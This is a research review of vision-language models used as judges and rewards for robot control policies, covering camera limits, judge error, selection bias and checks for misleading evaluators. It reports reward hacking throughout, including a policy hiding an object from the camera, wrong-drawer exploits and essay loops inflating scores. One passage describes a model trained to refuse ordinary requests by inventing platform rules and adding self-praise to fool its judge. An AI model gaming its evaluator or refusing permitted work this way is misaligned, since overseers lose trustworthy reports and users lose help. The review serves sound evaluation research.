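The best-known case involved human viewers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

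A single camera view gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object and a hand around it can look nearly the same. The raters preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training made that behaviour more common. This can happen without the policy knowing about the raters or trying to mislead them. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

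*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a vision-language judge scored clips whose camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the clips themselves, and they then rendered the videos again. The study does not report how many clips were affected or whether the judge scored them too high or too low.

People who rated clips for the same study could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. The Reward Design Agent's judge must score every subtask, even if the frames do not show what happened.

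### The video does not contain the quantity

Some quantities, such as contact force, are not visible from any camera angle. In the Assistax care tasks, the benchmark score counts the steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition, but video can show only the tool's position. One Assistax policy pressed with a dangerous force of more than 3 kilonewtons, which could look much like a light scratch on video.

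Speed is hard to estimate from video. In the videos that Sadikoglu and colleagues used to evaluate ROOT, the camera follows the robot, so a running robot stays near the middle of the picture. They therefore use the rating prompt to instruct the judge to look at movement relative to the floor. This may let the judge distinguish running from standing still, but probably not 0.5 metres per second from 0.6.

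### The frames miss a brief event

The Reward Design Agent and *A Bird's-Eye View* both show their judges 20 frames per rollout. A button-press attempt lasts 500 steps, so evenly spaced frames are about 26 steps apart. If, for example, the arm taps the button for 10 steps and the button then springs back, the whole tap could fall between two frames and the judge would not see it.

The chance that a frame falls within those 10 steps is about 10 in 26, or 38%. Otherwise, the frame shows an arm beside an unpressed button, even though a test that requires only one successful step counts the rollout as a success. Judging three rollouts helps only if the tap comes at a different time in each.

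Missing frames can also lead the judge to score a bad policy too highly. A blow hard enough to break the panel might last only two or three steps. The frames before and after it could show the arm approaching the button and then resting on it, which looks like an ordinary press.

### The model misreads what is visible

A model can also get the outcome wrong even when the video shows it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and designed partly to estimate progress. The model rated videos of a real robot arm on a scale of 1 to 5.

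In one video, the arm had to pull out a drawer. The gripper ended up to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the video 5. In another, the arm opened the drawer and the model gave it 2. A loop that relied on these two scores would keep the reward that failed instead of the one that worked. In the third video, the arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The model gave it 5, although the monkey was still in the air above the towel when the video ended.

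When asked to describe the first drawer video, the model identified the objects correctly, then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that it filled in the usual steps of such a task from partial evidence. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper in front of the handle and left out the drawer opening. The model gave both descriptions in response to a request separate from the scoring, so they are only indirect evidence of how it scored the videos.

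### The instruction does not settle what counts

A judge with a clear view of the behaviour may still disagree with a coded metric because their scores are based on different interpretations of the instruction. ROOT's instruction for the crab crawl calls for coordinated leg movements and a low, stable body, but does not specify which legs should move together. The coded metric checks whether the two legs on the same side move together.

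A robot that crawls sideways by moving diagonally opposite legs together could follow the instruction and still score badly on the metric, so a judge that accepts this movement is not necessarily wrong. ROOT's instruction for trotting is more precise because it names the pairs of legs that should move together.

### How much people can tell from video

*A Bird's-Eye View* tested how well people can judge policies from video. Two of its authors rated 257 clips from 22 tasks on five-point scales for completion and naturalness, but did not rate naturalness on the MuJoCo tasks. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

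The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same filmed attempts, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The correlation measures how similarly the two rank the attempts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Environment | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
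| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On Assistax, human raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. The scales may also explain part of the difference. The benchmark score is a share of steps, so a policy that touches the target for half the attempt scores 0.5, while a rater might consider the task complete. The correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

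On HumanoidBench, people gave lower scores than the benchmark's own reward, which was the reference in this comparison. A policy can satisfy that reward by hopping backwards, so the low correlation between the ratings and the reward does not show that the raters were wrong. They may have been the better judges on these tasks. The average rating was also only 0.10, so there was little variation in the ratings to compare with the reward.

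The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, but these figures come from only 24 and 17 shared clips, respectively. When a rater unknowingly scored the same clip twice, the two scores correlated at 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. Some of the disagreement about naturalness may therefore reflect each rater's own uncertainty, as well as different ideas of what the movement should look like.

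All of these results come from people watching video. *A Bird's-Eye View* only hypothesizes that judgments people cannot make accurately from video will also be hard for vision-language models. This is plausible for contact force, which video does not record. It is less certain for quick movements or small differences in position, where a model's ability and the number of frames it receives could matter more.

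The study also compared one model, Claude Opus 5, with the human raters. People's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the benchmark score was low, middle or high. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on middling ones, but its average gap rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring policies.

A judge can't overrate a policy by much near the top of the scale, so most of that gap probably came from ratings that were too low. This would be a problem late in a search, when several policies may work and the loop has to choose the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests this could limit how good a policy an unsupervised search can find.

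### Where ROOT's ratings and measurements disagree

Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V gave ROOT's final video ratings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro described videos during the search.

The table shows some of the disagreements between these ratings and the accuracy measured in the simulator. LAPP, one of the methods compared, learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded attempts.

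| Task and method | Video rating, out of 5 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot, Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot, LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Canter, CARD | 3.50 | 19.1% |
| Canter, LAPP | 3.22 | 70.8% |
| Crab crawl, ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Crab crawl, Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |

The two best-rated trotting policies in the table have ratings of 4.67 and 4.61, but their accuracies differ by 77 percentage points. The published ratings are consistent with each being an average of 18 marks, from three judges, two rating scales and three rollouts. If so, a single point on one mark would account for the difference in ratings.

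The 9.8% does not mean that the robot trotted correctly only 9.8% of the time. For trotting, the accuracy is

$$A = 100 \times S \times V \times C \times M$$

where $S$ measures survival, $V$ how well the robot follows the commanded speed, $C$ whether the right feet touch the ground together, and $M$ smoothness. Because the formula multiplies the four scores, moderate faults in all of them can produce a very low result. Four scores of 0.56 would give 9.8%, and so would three perfect scores and one of 0.098.

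The judges rated only posture, style and limb coordination. They received the task description, video from three angles and simulator data on falls. The description asked for a steady forward speed, but the accuracy measure used a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. A robot that trotted well at the wrong speed could therefore deserve a high rating but have low accuracy.

If the low accuracy came from $C$ instead, the judges would have missed a wrong leg pattern that they were supposed to detect. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not report the four scores separately, so the result does not show which explanation is right. They cite LAPP's high ratings and low accuracy as evidence that video ratings cannot establish correct coordination. But LAPP's 0.0% is ambiguous in the same way, since a near-zero score on any one factor would produce it.

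The canter results are stronger evidence of judge error. Canter accuracy combines survival with the share of detected gait cycles that match the requested three-beat pattern, and does not include speed. The judge rated CARD higher than LAPP, although CARD's accuracy was much lower. But half of each rating concerned posture and style, so CARD's policy may have looked better in those respects.

In HalfCheetah, where the goal was speed, two policies received the same rating of 4.11, although their scores for average speed multiplied by survival were 1.79 and 7.08. The fault is mainly in the rating scales, which had no item for speed, so a judge could follow them correctly and still rate a slow policy and a fast one equally.

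For the crab crawl, the coded metric may be less reliable than the video rating. Text2Reward had the highest accuracy but a low video rating, while people preferred ROOT's policy to those of the other methods taken together. The metric also counts any foot below 5 cm as touching the ground and may raise that limit if it detects too little contact, so it can count a foot in the air as touching.

### RoboReward's test on real robots

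Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues built a larger direct test, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots. A judge receives an instruction and a video, then rates the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (full completion). Error is the average distance between the judge's score and the correct label. If all five labels were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

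Most public robot videos show successful attempts, which do not test whether a judge can recognise failure. The test therefore pairs some of these videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The test also includes successful videos cut short to create partial attempts. The RoboArena part contains actual successes and failures, with progress scores from people.

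Two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, were trained on about 45,000 other examples. One version has 4 billion parameters and the other has 8 billion. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Judge | Average error, full test | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
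| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before the training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before the training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models tested. The clearest evidence that specialised training helps comes from comparing each trained model with its original version, because the two have the same size and basic design. The gain from training was smaller on RoboArena than on the full test, whose other examples were partly made in the same way as the training data.

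The training data must include failures. The researchers trained another 4B model on the RoboArena data and the successful demonstrations, without the altered instructions or shortened videos. Its average error on the full test was 1.450, higher than before training. Robot data alone is not enough, and a judge trained on too few failures may become worse at recognising them.

GPT-5 mini's second place is harder to interpret because the labels may favour it. The same version of the model helped create the altered instructions and check the labels. One person then verified each test example, but saw the proposed label and GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini's error was higher than that of the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

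Performance also varied widely between robots and tasks. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel, so the overall average is a poor guide to how the judge would perform on a new task. The test covers only models available by early January 2026 and does not show how newer models compare.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used two of the judges to train a real robot arm. The judge's score served directly as the reward, and no language model rewrote any reward code. They tested each resulting policy in 20 attempts:

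| Source of the reward | Moves the toy monkey | Opens the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate judge produced better policies on both tasks, but still did worse than a person. In separate simulated experiments on three tasks, judge accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. These results support using accuracy tests to choose a judge, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain because there were only two real tasks and 20 attempts per policy.

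### Small changes in progress

A judge may distinguish a complete failure from a success but miss the smaller differences that matter when most candidates nearly work. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RoboPulse, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of moments from robot recordings, simulations and videos of people doing tasks. The judge must decide whether the later moment in each pair shows progress or a step backwards, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

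The table compares general models with *process reward models*, which estimate how far a task has progressed at each moment. It gives the share of correct answers for small, medium and large changes.

| Judge | Small | Medium | Large | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 80% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| GVL | 63% | 72% | 78% | 71% |
| VLAC | 61% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 67% | 77% | 66% |
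| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48% | 57% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% | 62% | 53% |

On large changes, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model, did nearly as well as the process reward models GVL and VLAC. On small changes, all three general models performed close to chance, while Robo-Dopamine, also a process reward model, was still right four times out of five.

The results again favour specialised training, but the comparison has some weaknesses. Several people, including Huajie Tan and Yuheng Ji, worked on both Robo-Dopamine and RoboPulse, and RoboPulse uses Robo-Dopamine's method for measuring the size of a change. The judges also received different inputs to suit their usual formats. Ji and colleagues group GVL with models trained on robot recordings, but Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe it as a way of using a general vision-language model. GVL's result may therefore be due more to how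 it presents the task than to specialised training.

In their framework, a process reward model gives each moment $x$ a progress value $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The progress between two moments is then

$$S(x_i,x_j)=\Phi(x_j)-\Phi(x_i)$$

If a judge gives each frame its own value, and the value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, the two gains of 0.3 add up to the total gain of 0.6. A judge that scores each pair of frames separately might report two gains of 0.3 but a total gain of only 0.4. Gains that add up can still come from wrong values, because a model that mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp could make the same mistake in every frame.

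Ji and colleagues used Robo-Dopamine to evaluate policies that almost never completed a block-sorting task. By its estimates, π0 got at least three-quarters of the way in 40% of attempts, while OpenVLA-OFT did so in 6%. A revision loop could use that difference when nearly every policy fails. However, the estimates may still be inaccurate for this task, despite good results on RoboPulse.

In August 2026, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduced RoboPulse++, another benchmark for testing these models.

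RoboPulse compares two moments from the same recording, while a revision loop has to compare different policies. RoboPulse also leaves out stretches where progress is unclear. RoboRewardBench compares results across separate recordings, but its scores depend only on the final state, so a robot that throws a package onto its target could get the same score of 5 as one that pushes it there gently.

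## What happens when the search optimises against a fallible judge?

Tests such as RoboRewardBench measure a judge's average error over a fixed set of videos. A revision loop uses the judge to score many policies and keeps the highest-scoring one. A policy can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so overrated policies are more common among the winners than among all candidates.

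### How a lucky score wins

Suppose a search trains 40 policies whose true quality, $q$, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores each policy as $s = q + e$, where $e$ is an independent error with the same distribution. Since the error averages zero, the judge is right on average.

The variances add up, so the judged scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 40 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.161, which gives the winner an expected score of

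$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}] = 2.161 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.06$$

Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any judged score is quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.53. A perfect judge would have found a policy with a quality of 2.16.

Averaging several ratings of each policy helps if their errors are independent. With four ratings, the error variance falls to 1/4, and quality then accounts for 80% of the winner's score. But the ratings may share an error, for example because they all come from the same camera angle, and averaging does not remove it.

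| Judge | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| One rating | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| Average of four ratings, independent errors | 2.42 | 1.93 |
| Average of four ratings, half the error variance shared | 2.75 | 1.70 |
| Average of four ratings, all of the error shared | 3.06 | 1.53 |

The ERA-U recipe takes two scores from its judge. If the errors in those scores were independent, taking two would raise the winner's quality from 1.53 to 1.76, but the same model scoring the same frames will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

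The judge's errors harm the search only when they favour some policies over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so an error that is identical for every policy does no harm.

A larger search increases both the winner's true quality and how much its score overstates that quality. With eight candidates, the winner scores 2.01 and has a true quality of 1.01, while with 400 it scores 4.20 and has a true quality of 2.10. This overstatement can distort comparisons between methods. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems with identical true performance on a language-model benchmark, one of which tries more variants. If each system reports its best score on the same data used to select it, the system that tries more variants tends to look better. LEARN-Opt's best-of-ten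 results have a similar bias.

### What changes when candidates descend from earlier winners

The calculation treats the 40 policies as independent, but in a revision loop the later rewards are based on earlier winners. They therefore tend to be similar, which gives the search less variety to choose from.

When the judge overrates a winning policy, it may also overrate later policies trained on revisions of the same reward, depending on the cause of the error. If the policy won because of one lucky rollout, the error will not carry over. If it won because its reward trained it to hide the button with the gripper, revisions of that reward will probably train the same habit, and the judge will keep overrating the resulting policies.

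Keeping the incumbent until a new candidate beats it does not remove the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a revision that makes a system one unit worse, where the measured change has a standard error of one unit. About 16% of such revisions would beat the incumbent by luck, and these would appear to improve the system by about half a unit on average.

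A policy that scored high by luck can also block a better one. Suppose the loop keeps the winner from the first calculation, which scored 3.06 but has a true quality of 1.53. A new policy with a true quality of 2 would need an error above 1.06 to replace it, which happens about one time in seven.

### Rare errors at the top of the scale

If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, testing more candidates still improves the selected policy on average. This is no longer guaranteed if the judge gives a few bad policies very high scores.

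Suppose the judge scores 98% of candidate rewards correctly. The other 2% teach the arm to hide the button, and the judge scores the resulting policies higher than any genuine press. A search over eight independent candidates has a 15% chance of including at least one such policy. The chance rises to 55% with 40 candidates and to almost 100% with 400. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but the larger searches are more likely to return a policy that never presses the button.

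### Three degrees of pressure

Optimisation pressure on a judge is weakest when it only picks among finished policies, because those policies were trained on reward code and the judge had no influence on their training. Selection can make an existing flaw more common among the chosen policies, but only up to a limit. If one candidate in 10,000 has a particular flaw, the chance that the winner among 40 candidates has it is at most 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%.

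The Reward Design Agent and ROOT optimise harder against the judge because they use a model's comments on the rollouts to write the next reward. The comments reveal the judge's criteria to the reward writer, so the search no longer has to find a high-scoring behaviour by chance.

Optimisation pressure is greatest when the judge's score is the training reward, because the learning algorithm repeatedly changes the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A full Reward Design Agent search on HumanoidBench needs judgments of about 120 rollouts, whereas the policy received roughly 77,000 judgments in one experiment, described below, that used a judge as the training reward.

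Wahi makes a similar distinction for language models between changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. He also shows why stronger optimisation does not always do more damage. It may never reach the judge's errors if they lie far from anything the policy does, whereas even a small change can make a mistake common if the judge overrates it and the policy already makes it fairly often.

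### When comments guide the next reward

Suppose the judge's feedback is that the gripper keeps drifting away from the button. The reward writer adds a penalty for moving away, and the next policy holds the gripper over the button, hiding it from view. The frames now look like a steady press, so the judge gives the top score and the loop keeps the new reward, without either model detecting the error.

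The idea comes from work on text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 23 college application essays. A second copy of the model scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, which the first copy used to write the next version. They repeated this five times per essay. People then rated the essays using the same scoring guide, and each person saw at most one version of each essay.

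With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell at the last rewrite. Only the human ratings for grammar and punctuation kept improving along with the judge's scores. This divergence is called in-context reward hacking because neither copy of the model received any training, and only the text in their prompts changed.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones, so using GPT-3.5 as a judge does not by itself explain the inflation. Scores were inflated when the writer and the judge saw the same history, and more so when that history was longer. When they saw different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores was no longer statistically significant.

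Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model make the same mistakes about quality, and that a shared history leads them towards an essay that both misjudge. The effect was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Both are much older than the models in recent revision loops, so the size of the effect may differ now.

The Reward Design Agent similarly uses GPT-5 both to write the rewards and to judge the policies. As judge, GPT-5 also sees the reward code and the reworded subtasks, so it shares some of the reward writer's context, though not a running conversation like the one in the essay experiment. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues did not test whether this shared context inflates the judge's scores.

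*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test results and found that even recent models often changed their programs to fit those results. Similarly, if a judge missed a successful button press, a reward writer might rewrite a reward that already worked.

Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

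There is some evidence from robotics that comments improve a policy's behaviour as well as its score from the judge. Removing ROOT's video descriptions lowered its movement accuracy, and a policy could not raise that measure merely by looking better on video. However, the experiment did not measure whether some comments also led the reward writer towards the judge's errors.

### When the score is the training reward

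In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL 8B to supply rewards directly, without a language model writing or revising reward code. One estimates how much of a task the robot has completed, one judges whether the task is finished, and one judges whether the current frame or an earlier one is closer to the goal.

The policy first learned ManiSkill tasks by imitation, then trained with PPO for about 768,000 steps. The frozen reward model scored the current image every ten steps, and the policy received that score as its reward until the next query. The simulator measured the final success rate.

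| Reward during the further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress estimate | 58.9% |
| Decision on whether the task is finished | 57.0% |
| Comparison with an earlier frame | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL, progress estimate | 54.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model's gain of 3.3 percentage points is about two-thirds of the gain from the simulator's reward. The starting policy's results also have a standard deviation of 3.3 points across evaluation seeds, and each condition had only one training run, so another run could change the order of several rows.

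Wu and colleagues do not test whether the policy learned to exploit the reward model, or report which failures became more common or whether the reward rose faster than true success. They checked the models against simulator signals on 80 recorded attempts. The progress model separated good states from bad ones better on rollouts from the newly trained policy (0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) than on rollouts from the starting policy (0.87). This is encouraging, but a good average may still hide a particular mistake that the judge rewards.

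Their tests on real robots apply less optimisation pressure, because the judge only selects which of 60 rollouts per task the policy is trained to imitate. Filtering alone can still make a policy much worse. In the drawer task, success rose from 46.7% to 61.7% with the specialised progress model but fell to 18.3% with untrained Qwen3-VL. In another task, pulling a tissue from a box, untrained Qwen3-VL did slightly better than the specialised model.

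*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a clearer failure. A policy was trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only a general vision-language model's judgements of success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model had often labelled attempts successful too early, and the policy learned to produce those false successes.

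### A wrong drawer that looks like progress

A policy can also exploit its judge while getting better at the real task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. The upper drawer was already partly open, and they counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the arm opened that drawer further without completing the requested task. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed this way in 14.1%.

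The table shows the change after training on two visual reward models or on the simulator's measure of task completion:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error in the test by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, but the mistake still spread. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement with all three rewards.

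Robometer also looked accurate on average. It would score a random success from the starting policy above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Most of the other failures made so little progress that they were easy to recognise, which raised the average.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

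$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of a rollout $\tau$ before and after training, $r$ is the judge's score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training resists change. A rollout becomes more common if it scores above the rollouts it can replace, even if it scores no higher than a true success.

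For example, suppose training doubles the weight of successes and wrong-drawer attempts relative to all other failures. Successes would rise from 17.2% to 26.2%, and wrong-drawer attempts from 14.1% to 21.5%. Both would replace attempts in which the arm did very little. If the judge recognised the wrong drawer and only successes gained weight, wrong-drawer attempts would fall to 12.0%.

Another experiment on the drawer task, which started from a different policy, supports this account. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after five training runs on Robometer's scores. Of the attempts that had failed before training, but not as wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

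They also tested the formula on a task in which the arm had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy instead. They used the starting policy's rollouts to predict in which of three cube arrangements training would increase wrong-object stacks. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

The drawer policies then ran on a real arm without more training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure. Each figure comes from 120 attempts.

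### Text models that learned to fool their judges

Research on language models has followed this kind of training for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges scored immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained other language models to earn high scores from the small judges.

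The models trained against judges without reasoning eventually received almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and the reference judge.

However, the strongest of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay about good habits, for example, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then added a line suggesting that its answer had ended, followed by praise for the refusal and an invented rule prohibiting the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to guard against it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

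The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the trained model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative writing test. A high score from a stronger or different judge therefore did not show that the answers were useful. The Reward Design Agent's final ratings rely on a similar separation between judges.

Accuracy on fixed examples had given little indication of these differences. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the reference judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet training against them produced very different results. The reference judge's scores for models trained against reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps before increasing sharply, so a shorter experiment could have missed the strategy.

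### Coding agents whose failures are harder to recognise

A judge's error can also change when nobody trains against it. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied patches that 35 versions of one software agent system wrote for the same 250 bug reports. Tests showed which patches worked. Three language models judged each patch from the bug report and the code, without seeing the test results.

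The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents. Among failed patches for the same issue, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half, depending on the judge. A follow-up on the same issues with eight versions of another agent system found a similar pattern.

This comparison is observational, so it does not show that improving an agent causes the judge to make more mistakes. The tests can also reject correct patches, but a separate model with access to the official solution reviewed a sample, and its reviews gave no sign that these errors were more common among stronger agents.

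Li also tried to correct each judge's scores with error rates measured on an earlier version of the agent. This increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the error rates had changed and the correction magnified small errors. A revision loop could have the same problem if its designer checked a judge on first-round policies and then trusted it on fifth-round ones.

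In another of his tests, one customer-service agent often messaged the customer in the same turn as it used a tool, which the written policy prohibited but the benchmark did not penalise. One judge penalised this habit and preferred an agent that scored nine points lower on the benchmark. The judge's definition of success was stricter than the benchmark's and may have been reasonable. A visual judge could similarly prefer a slow robot that moves naturally to a fast one with a higher benchmark score.

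### What applies to control policies

The calculation of the winner's score applies to any search with noisy scores, whether the candidates are essays, patches or robot policies. The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates vary and how many errors the ratings share. CriticHack also shows directly that a control policy can learn behaviour that a visual judge overrates.

The exploit that Liu, Yu and colleagues found is less likely to transfer in the same form, because an arm that can only move its gripper cannot write praise for the judge. In the Reward Design Agent, however, the judge also reads the reward code. A comment or a component name such as "confirmed press" might influence its verdict even if the component measures only distance, though no experiment has tested this.

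It is also unclear whether visual judges become more generous as control policies improve. Li found this pattern for failed software patches, but in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 probably underrated successful robot policies. Wu and colleagues' progress model became better at separating good states from bad ones after training. These studies measure different kinds of error, so they do not establish a common trend.

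ERA-U's high benchmark scores suggest that optimising against a visual judge can still help at the scale of current revision loops. None of the robot experiments has run such a loop for hundreds of rounds against one frozen visual judge with people rating the policies throughout, so it is not known whether, or when, the judge's scores would start to rise without the behaviour improving.

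## Which checks can expose a misleading evaluator?

A team can find some faults in an evaluator before training any policies, but can find others only by watching what the search selects. Few projects publish such checks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, found that benchmarks often omit the judge's error rate and do not routinely report how many accepted attempts were failures.

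### Can the evaluator observe the outcome?

The quickest check, which takes a few minutes per task, is to show a person exactly the frames the judge receives and ask whether the robot achieved the task, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. If people often cannot tell, the judge is probably guessing. This check can expose a hidden button or a badly placed camera, but not a judge that misreads a clear picture. The evidence for it is one incident in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where people found that clips were obscured after a judge had already scored them.

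When video is not enough, the judge can also receive recorded states, as in the ERA recipes. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested how much this helps. Ten people who knew the racing game watched pairs of trained agents and chose the better driver in each pair. GPT-4.1 then judged the same pairs from different inputs:

| Who judged, and from what | Agreement with people |
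|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, video only | 63% |
| GPT-4.1, recorded driving data only | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, video and driving data | 74% |
| Another person, video only | 79% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Adding the driving data to the video raised agreement by 11 points, while adding video to the data raised it by 3, which is too little to distinguish from chance with at most 100 distinct pairs. People did best with video alone, so the video contained useful information that GPT-4.1 did not extract. Recorded states can therefore help even when the camera view is good, but adding them also means that a mislabelled column or a wrong sign can mislead the judge.

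### Does the measuring equipment work?

Sometimes the evaluator has nothing to observe because the recording failed. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that builds a whole training pipeline, from installing the simulator to tuning the learning algorithm. Each stage ends at a *gate*, a set of checks that the work must pass before the next stage starts.

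In the task stage, one gate sends random actions to the robot and checks that the robot reaches the commanded poses. In the reward stage, a gate checks that the reward is finite and that its components combine to give the total at every step. Another gate compares video frames to confirm that the robot moves. After a failure, the agent receives the error and the observed values and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system prompts the user for help.

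Li and colleagues tested the gates on a cube-pushing task, running each of five stages ten times. With gates, 48 of the 50 runs succeeded, compared with 41 without them. The reward stage succeeded nine times out of ten with gates and six without, but ten runs are too few to establish a difference for one stage. The clearest benefit came from a fault that only the gates caught, in which the rendering code produced no frames but the program exited normally and the stage reported success.

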